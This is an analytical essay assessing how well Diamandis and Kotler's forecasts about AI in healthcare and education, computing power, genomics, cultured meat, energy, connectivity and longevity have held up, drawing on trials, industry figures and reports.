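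Researchers have gone further in the laboratory. Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy?* describes how a team at Johns Hopkins University had a da Vinci robot operate on pig gallbladders without a surgeon at the controls. One part of the AI planned each step in ordinary language and gave corrections, and another turned those instructions into precise movements. The robot completed the 17-step task of clipping and cutting the duct and artery in all eight attempts. The gallbladders had already been removed from the pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with the animal's breathing. In a real operation, a surgeon would still have had to open the patient, expose the gallbladder, deal with complications and finish the operation.

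Diamandis and Kotler make a good argument about practice. Every robot of the same model could learn from every operation, while human surgeons can't copy their skill to a colleague. The difficulty is performing the first few thousand operations safely. Elon Musk is more impatient, and said on Diamandis's podcast in January 2026 that Tesla's Optimus robots could surpass human surgeons within three years. eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* reports that experts disagree. Before patients could sensibly refuse a human surgeon, they would need approved robots, hospitals willing to accept liability and evidence from human trials, and four years is very little time for all of that.

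### Teaching without a teacher

The education chapter of the 2020 book criticizes the "batch processing" of children. It argues that every child is wired differently, so no standard set of lessons can work best for all, and that "one-size-fits-all is no match for the app store" (quoted in Hughey, 2020, *'Future is Faster' offers ultimately uplifting journey*). In 21st Century Tech's *Peter Diamandis Shares His Views on Education in the 21st Century*, Diamandis described the intended replacement as an AI companion that would watch for boredom, frustration and curiosity, adjust the lesson, and be free to everyone, "just like Google".

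Diamandis had been working on an earlier version of this idea through XPRIZE. *Democratizing Learning Through Technology* (Diamandis, 2013) said that 250 million children could not read, write or do basic maths, and that meeting the demand would take more than 1.6 million new teachers by 2015. The next year, Diamandis announced the Global Learning XPRIZE, which offered $15 million for software that would let children teach themselves. *XPRIZE announces Global Learning XPRIZE* (Yirka, 2014) reported that five finalists would each get $1 million and test their software in 100 African villages, and that the winner would get $10 million.

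XPRIZE ran the field test in Tanzania with UNESCO, after looking for a partner "willing to take a chance on something audacious" (XPRIZE, 2018). The test was larger than planned, with nearly 3,000 children in about 170 villages using tablets for fifteen months. At the start, about three quarters of them had reportedly never been to school, and more than 90 percent could not read a word of Swahili. By the end, the share who could not read a word had halved. In 2019 two teams, Kitkit School and onebillion, split the $10 million prize.

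This was a success, since children who had never had a teacher learned to read words. But halving 90 percent leaves about 45 percent who still couldn't read a single word after more than a year with the software. The figure also compares the children's results with their own earlier results, so it doesn't show how much they would have learned without the software, although children outside school would probably not have learned much.

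Schools in Malawi then used onebillion's software alongside ordinary lessons. Education Next's *Taking Tablet Learning Global* describes classes of up to 200 children sitting on the floor while a teacher holds up the only book. Groups of pupils left class for 45 minutes a day to do reading or maths on solar-charged tablets. The Christensen Institute's *The future of learning unfolding in Malawi* describes a school with 3,683 pupils and 48 teachers, or about 77 pupils per teacher. Lessons this crowded are easy to improve on, so good results there don't show that the software could replace a teacher with a class of 25.

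### Khanmigo and the trials of AI tutors

Khan Academy, the nonprofit whose free video lessons *Abundance* had singled out, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. It runs on OpenAI's models and is meant to guide pupils with questions instead of giving them the answer. It costs American families $4 a month, and Khan Academy counted about 700,000 users through schools in 2024–25. Access spread quickly, but founder Sal Khan told the education news site Chalkbeat in 2026 that Khanmigo had been a non-event for many pupils, who hardly used it.

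Low use was a problem before AI tutors. Laurence Holt (2024), in *The 5 Percent Problem*, wrote that studies of Khan Academy and similar programmes often report large gains for pupils who use them as much as recommended, but that only about 5 percent do. Those pupils may well be more motivated than the rest, so the others might not gain as much from the same amount of use.

Randomised trials avoid this problem by choosing at random which pupils get the tutor. They usually measure the gain in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.15 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

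The most favourable result comes from a Harvard study, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025). Each of 194 physics students took one lesson at home with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a well-run class, with half taking them in the opposite order. The students learned more with the tutor, by 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, and typically in less time. But they were highly able students, and the experiment covered two lessons, with a test straight after each.

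Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) that a capable model can make pupils worse off. They gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school pupils either an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or just their notes and textbook. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but in an exam without it, its users did 17 percent worse than pupils who had only had their notes and textbook. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 percent and made no significant difference to exam scores.

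Angel Chung and colleagues (2026) more directly tested the book's claim about fitting lessons to each child. They gave 770 high school students in Taipei the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. For some students, software also chose the difficulty of the next problem, while the others worked through a fixed sequence. The students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the final exam. Personalised lessons seem to help, but by much less than the attack on "batch processing" suggests.

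In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) found that students gained 0.23 standard deviations in English after six weeks of after-school sessions with an AI chatbot. Teachers guided the sessions, and the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain probably came from the extra teaching time.

#### Why access is not enough

The pupils in Bastani's study show one way a good tutor can fail to teach. A pupil who wants to finish the homework can get the answer from the same software that would have explained it, and this gets easier as the software gets better at solving problems. Just over half of American teenagers told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, so adoption is wide, but not all of this use is tutoring.

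Motivation is probably the larger obstacle. An essay on Educational Technology Debate argues that schooling takes years of effort, and that supervision by caring adults is the only known way to keep children motivated for that long. The essay predates modern chatbots and overstates its case, since the children in Tanzania learned a good deal with little supervision. But Khanmigo's low use fits its argument well. Pupils have to notice they are confused, want to fix it, and know what to ask, and those who most need a tutor are often the least able to do this.

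Earlier efforts to give children computers ran into similar trouble. One Laptop per Child supplied cheap laptops to schools in poor countries, and critics quoted in Devex's *Can tablets really improve teaching in low income countries* call it a classic case of "American hubris". *Laptops in the Long Run*, by Santiago Cueto and colleagues, followed pupils in rural Peru for ten years after their schools received the laptops and found no significant improvement in academic performance. AI tutors can do far more than those laptops could, but they still need time in the school day and an adult who makes sure children use them.

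### Virtual-reality classrooms

Diamandis and Kotler also expected virtual reality to transform lessons. In Shortform's summary of the book, pupils might study history on a virtual Civil War battlefield and learn empathy by experiencing homelessness or racism through someone else's eyes. Kotler was bolder in Lisa Ryan's interview *How Tech Will Transform The World in 10 Years*, saying that the Holodeck, the *Star Trek* room that can simulate any place, was "being built right now" and would arrive before the end of the decade.

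Headsets can already show a convincing battlefield, but few schools use them regularly. Google withdrew Expeditions, its app for virtual school trips, in 2021. Shortform cites Meta's expensive, failed attempt to build a virtual world as a warning about the authors' vision. Nobody has built anything close to a Holodeck, which needs no headset and contains objects that people can touch.

The book's case for virtual reality rests partly on the view of some researchers that learning through several senses works better than anything else, but the evidence supports a much weaker claim. Wu, Yu and Gu (2020) combined 35 studies of lessons with headsets and found an average gain of 0.24 standard deviations over other methods. In an experiment by Makransky, Terkildsen and Mayer (2019), students felt more present in a virtual laboratory when they wore a headset but learned less than from the same simulation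 on a desktop screen.

### Verdicts

The table treats 2030 as the deadline for the forecasts without a date.

| Forecast | Capability | Adoption | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis and advice by phone | On time | Partly true | Not yet due |
| Apple, Amazon and Google as main healthcare providers | Partly true | Not yet due, unlikely | Too vague to score |
| Patients prefer a robot surgeon | Not yet due | Not yet due, unlikely | Not yet due |
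| Free AI tutor that fits lessons to each child | On time | Partly true | Partly true |
| Software that teaches children to read without a teacher | Partly true | Partly true | Partly true |
| Virtual-reality classrooms | On time | Not yet due, unlikely | Partly true |

Diamandis now seems to accept that outcomes matter most. In *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem* (2026), he said the best answer to the industry's loss of public trust was a reader's call to "prove out the abundance thesis" with results that people can see in their daily lives, including in health and education. Yet in Altucher's *The Next Big Pandemic*, Diamandis still predicts that the poorest person on Earth will "soon" have the best doctor and the best tutor for free. Free chatbots now offer part of that to anyone with a phone and an internet connection, but they can't examine a patient, perform an operation or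 make a bored child practise.

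## Did computing, genomics, food and other technologies improve as forecast?

### A laptop as powerful as a brain

The theory should hold best for computing, because Diamandis and Kotler say computers set the pace for every other exponential technology. In 2020 they wrote that the average thousand-dollar laptop would match a human brain in 2023, at roughly 10¹⁶ "cycles per second". They presumably meant calculations, since a laptop's clock runs at only a few billion cycles a second.

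In 2023 Apple was selling a MacBook Air with its M1 chip for $999. Apple rated the graphics processor in the best version of that chip at 2.6 trillion calculations a second, about 1/3,800 of the forecast speed. The chip also has a separate AI unit that does 11 trillion simpler operations a second, about 1/900 of the forecast. Both figures are peak speeds, so real programs run slower.

Closing a 3,800-fold gap takes about twelve doublings. At the authors' rate of one every eighteen months, the laptop would reach its target around 2041. The forecast failed, and much more expensive machines haven't reached the target either. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card that launched in 2025 at $2,000, not including the computer, has an advertised peak of about a third of 10¹⁶, and only with very low-precision arithmetic.

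The brain's speed is far less certain than the laptop's. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) multiplied the number of connections between brain cells by how often signals cross them and by the calculations needed to imitate each signal. All three numbers are uncertain, and they gave him a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second. The MacBook's AI unit had already reached the bottom of that range, but measured against the top, the laptop was another ten times further behind. A laptop that matched the brain's raw speed would still need the right software to think.

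Diamandis and Kotler added that twenty-five years later, in 2048, the average laptop would equal all the human brains on Earth. Going from one brain to nearly eight billion in that time takes about 33 doublings, or one every nine months. Their own rule of one doubling every eighteen months allows only about 17, a gain of roughly 100,000-fold. Even if the laptop had matched one brain in 2023, at that rate it would not match all of them until about 2072.

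The dates probably come from Kurzweil. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. He assumed that the doubling time would keep getting shorter. Diamandis and Kotler give nearly the same dates but a fixed doubling time, which is inconsistent with them.

### The price of AI

AI has become cheaper much faster than laptops have become more powerful. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later, a 750-fold drop. By comparison, if computing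 power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, the price of a calculation falls only 1.6-fold a year.

The laptop forecast is about calculations per dollar, which only better or cheaper chips can improve. Epoch AI tracks the price of reaching a fixed test score, which can fall because of newer chips, but also because of smaller models, better training, more efficient software or lower profit margins. Most of the 13-fold fall must therefore have causes other than cheaper calculations.

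Epoch AI's measure also has limits. It tracks the price of a level of performance that was once impressive, so someone who always wants the newest model won't see their bill fall 13-fold. Developers can tune models to do well on a familiar test. But the measure is closer to what buyers care about, and it supports the broader forecast that computing would keep giving people more for their money. The hardware forecast was too optimistic, but a forecast based on chips alone would have missed most of the improvement in AI.

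### Genomes, food and energy

The forecasts below for genomes, burgers, car range, connected devices, printed organs and the virtual-reality market use the wording of a list on the longevity website Live Forever Club, in which a reader set out 101 points from the 2020 book. The list may leave out qualifications that the book made, so the verdicts on these forecasts are slightly less certain. In the table, a deadline of "a few years" means the end of 2025.

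| Forecast | Deadline | Latest figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human genome read in an hour for $100 | A few years after 2020 | About $80 in materials; fastest result just under four hours | Partly true |
| A cultured-meat burger for about $5 | A few years after 2020 | No cultured beef burger on sale near that price | Failed |
| Cheaper solar power | None | 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, against 41.7 cents in 2010 | Too vague to score, but right in direction |
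| Cheaper batteries | None | $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, against $156 in 2019 | Too vague to score, but right in direction |
| 275 miles of range in a mid-range electric car | 2022 | Median US model: 257 miles in 2022, 283 in 2024 | Late |

#### The $100 genome

In his genome forecast, Kotler repeated a target from sequencing companies such as Illumina, the market leader. A smaller rival, Ultima Genomics, reached $100 first and announced an $80 genome in 2025. These prices cover the chemicals for a machine running at full capacity. They exclude the machine, the staff and the interpretation of the result, so a patient pays more.

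The forecast of a genome "in an hour" seems much more likely to mean how long a doctor waits for one patient's result than a laboratory's average output. That wait is still longer than an hour. In 2025 a team from Roche, the Broad Institute and Boston Children's Hospital set a record by going from a DNA sample to an analysed genome in 3 hours and 57 minutes. A laboratory with thousands of samples can already average more than one genome an hour. Illumina's largest machine takes about two days per run, but it reads many genomes at once and can complete more than 20,000 a year, or over two an hour.

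#### Cultured meat and vertical farms

Companies grow cultured meat from animal cells in tanks, without killing the animal. The first cultured burger, in 2013, cost $325,000. Smithsonian Magazine's *Test Tube Burgers Get a $324,989 Price Cut* reported that the burger's creator, Mark Post, expected to make one for about $11 soon. Fortune (2016) reported that Memphis Meats, the company named in the forecast, was spending $18,000 to grow a pound of beef. At that rate, a quarter-pound burger would have cost $4,500. To reach $5 by the end of 2025, the cost had to halve about once a year.

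In 2021 David Humbird, a chemical engineer, estimated that a very large factory might produce cultivated meat for $17 a pound under favourable conditions. The reader's list gives this figure as the cost in 2023, which would make the forecast look almost correct, but nobody has built such a factory, and nobody was selling the meat at that price.

Diamandis and Kotler were closer, though only partly right, when they forecast that within a few years people would eat animal protein without harming any animals. Singapore allowed the sale of cultured chicken in December 2020, and the United States followed in June 2023. Memphis Meats, by then called Upside Foods, served its chicken at a restaurant in San Francisco. The quantities were tiny, and in 2024 Florida and Alabama became the first American states to ban sales of cultured meat.

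Faster computers can help researchers choose cells and design food for them, but the cells still have to divide in sterile steel tanks. Fortune reported that Memphis Meats needed three weeks to grow one meatball. Better chips don't eliminate that wait, and larger tanks cost more and are harder to keep free of bacteria.

Plenty, a Californian company that grows vegetables indoors under electric lights, ran into a similar problem. Diamandis and Kotler cited its yields as 350 times those of outdoor farmland, with less than 1 percent of the water. The same numbers appear in a profile by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), which Plenty's founders attended, but there the yield is "up to" 350 times. According to the profile, a 100,000-square-foot farm near Seattle would begin deliveries in the first half of 2018.

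Plenty opened a farm of about that size in Compton, near Los Angeles, in 2023. It closed the farm less than two years later and filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2025, but kept a strawberry farm in Virginia. Other large vertical farming companies also went bankrupt or closed.

Yield per square foot is a poor guide to whether a vertical farm can make money. Stacking plants saves land, which is a small part of the cost of lettuce, but replaces free sunlight with electricity. In a 2021 industry survey, vertical farms reported using an average of 38.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of produce, compared with 5.4 for greenhouses. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity alone would cost a vertical farm nearly $4 per kilogram.

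#### Solar power, batteries and electric cars

Diamandis and Kotler describe energy as a problem of access rather than scarcity, and say exponential technology is good at solving it. Solar power is good evidence for their view. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 90 percent between 2010 and 2024. That is about 15 percent a year, which halves the cost about every four years.

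Battery prices have fallen more slowly since the book came out. BloombergNEF's annual price survey found that the average lithium-ion pack cost 31 percent less in 2025 than in 2019. At that pace, the price takes about eleven years to halve. It rose in 2022, when lithium became expensive. Both technologies have become much cheaper, which matters to ordinary people, but neither has come close to the pace of Moore's law.

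The range forecast missed by 18 miles. According to the US Department of Energy, the median electric model on sale in America had a range of 257 miles in 2022, 270 in 2023 and 283 in 2024. The forecast would be rated "on time" if judged by cars sold instead of models offered, because Bloomberg calculated a sales-based average of 291 miles for 2022. But long-range Teslas made up much of those sales, so the median model better represents an average mid-range car.

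### Internet users and connected devices

*Abundance* forecast three billion new internet users within eight years. According to totals in Daily Maverick, the number of people online rose from about two billion when the book appeared to 4.5 billion in 2020, a gain of 2.5 billion. It reached about five billion in 2022, so the forecast came true two years late.

Diamandis made a bolder forecast in the 2020 interview with Ryan, saying that three large satellite networks and 5G would make it possible to connect eight billion people by 2024. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, estimated that about six billion people were online in 2025 and 2.2 billion were not. The forecast is partly true if it meant only that people would be able to connect, since mobile broadband signals reach about 96 percent of the world's population. Most people who are still offline live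 within range of a signal, so more satellites won't help them much if they can't afford a phone or don't know how to use one.

The authors cited Project Loon as a new way to reach such people. It used high-altitude balloons in place of phone masts, and they said Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already rolling it out. Loon started a commercial service in Kenya in July 2020, six months after the book came out, and Alphabet announced its closure in January 2021. The balloons worked, but Loon's chief executive said the company had not found a way to get costs low enough for a lasting business.

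Some of Loon's work survived in Taara, which sends data between ground stations on beams of light. The Moonshot Podcast, made by the Alphabet laboratory that developed both projects, presents Taara as Loon's legacy and describes a link across the Congo, the world's deepest river. Taara is useful, but it replaces a cable between two fixed points, whereas Loon was meant to connect phones directly from the sky.

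The forecast of 500 billion connected devices by 2030 will almost certainly fail. RFID Roundup's *Number of active IoT devices expected to reach 24.1 billion in 2030* (2020) reported the research firm Transforma Insights' count of 7.6 billion devices at the end of 2019. Reaching 500 billion would have required growth of 46 percent a year for eleven years, but Transforma expected 11 percent. Another firm, IoT Analytics, put the 2025 total at 21 billion, which would have to grow by nearly 90 percent a year to reach 500 billion by 2030.

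A generous scorer could still judge the forecast correct by counting radio tags as devices. Manufacturers shipped more than 50 billion of them in 2024, mostly for clothes and parcels, and could produce several hundred billion over a decade. But these tags have no battery or internet connection of their own, and many are thrown away with the packaging.

### Printed organs, virtual reality and quantum computers

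Diamandis and Kotler relayed a prediction that 3D-printed organs would reach the market by 2023. That forecast failed by a wide margin. In February 2023, *3D-printed organs may soon be a reality* (Barber, 2023) described scientists at Wake Forest printing tissues and miniature organs for research. Surgeons have implanted simpler printed parts, including an outer ear made from a patient's own cartilage cells in 2022. A heart or kidney is much harder to print because it needs a dense network of blood vessels to keep its cells alive. In September 2023, a Stanford team received $26 million in federal money to implant a printed heart in a pig within five years.

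The forecast of a virtual-reality market of about $35 billion by the mid-2020s may rest on a misunderstanding. Business Insider's *Here's where the big money will be made in virtual reality* attributed that number to the bank Goldman Sachs, as the yearly size of the whole virtual and augmented reality industry in 2025. Goldman's main forecast in 2016 was $80 billion, with $45 billion for hardware and $35 billion for software. If the virtual-reality forecast came from the same source, it presented the software portion of an estimate for both technologies as the total for virtual reality alone.

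Market researchers' estimates of the virtual-reality market in 2024 ranged from about $16 billion to $67 billion, depending on what they included, so the forecast is too vague to score. The lower estimates seem more realistic, judging by company accounts. Meta sells the most headsets, and its whole virtual and augmented reality division took in $2.1 billion in 2024 and lost $17.7 billion.

Quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations, are a good test of the doubling theory. Diamandis and Kotler cite "Rose's law", named after a founder of the Canadian company D-Wave, which holds that the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) doubles every year. D-Wave released a machine with about 5,000 qubits in 2020. Five yearly doublings would have given 160,000 in 2025, but its new machine that year had about 4,400. D-Wave had chosen, probably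 sensibly, to improve the quality of the qubits and the connections between them, so the technology continued to improve even though the growth law failed.

### Forecasts that are not yet due

One of the boldest forecasts Kotler and his co-author make in the 2020 book is that the entire market for social media marketing will vanish in ten to twelve years, or by 2030 to 2032. They expect AI assistants to make most buying decisions, which would leave advertisers with nobody to persuade. So far the market has grown. Meta's advertising revenue rose from $84 billion in 2020 to more than $160 billion in 2024. AI shopping assistants could still hurt this business, but a market of that size is very unlikely to disappear within six years.

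*The Future Is Faster than You Think* also relays an estimate by Richard Foster of Yale that 40 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, will be gone in ten years. The Atlas Society's *Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler, "The Future Is Faster than You Think"* lists this estimate among the book's main claims about business. The economist Mark Perry found that only 52 companies from the 1955 list were still on it in 2019, a loss of about 30 percent every ten years. Many of the missing companies had merged or shrunk. A result near 40 percent in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence of unusual disruption.

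The forecast with the largest consequences is about "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. Kurzweil told the authors that the general public was probably ten to twelve years from reaching it, which means 2030 to 2032. They also cite Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, who thought it was thirty years away. Reimagining the Future (2020), a blog by a reader of the book, notes that they allow for Kurzweil being wrong by "a decade or two" and would still count 100 becoming "the new 60" as a major step. That allowance could keep the forecast open until the 2050s.

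Diamandis remains confident. In the interview with Ryan, he said the coming decade should add at least ten healthy years to a person's life, and in March 2025 TechSpot quoted him urging people to avoid "dying from something stupid" because escape velocity was so close. A population near escape velocity should gain about a year of life expectancy every year, but American life expectancy at birth rose only from 78.8 years in 2019 to 79.0 in 2024. The pandemic explains much of that poor result, and life expectancy at birth is only a rough guide to how long people already alive will live.
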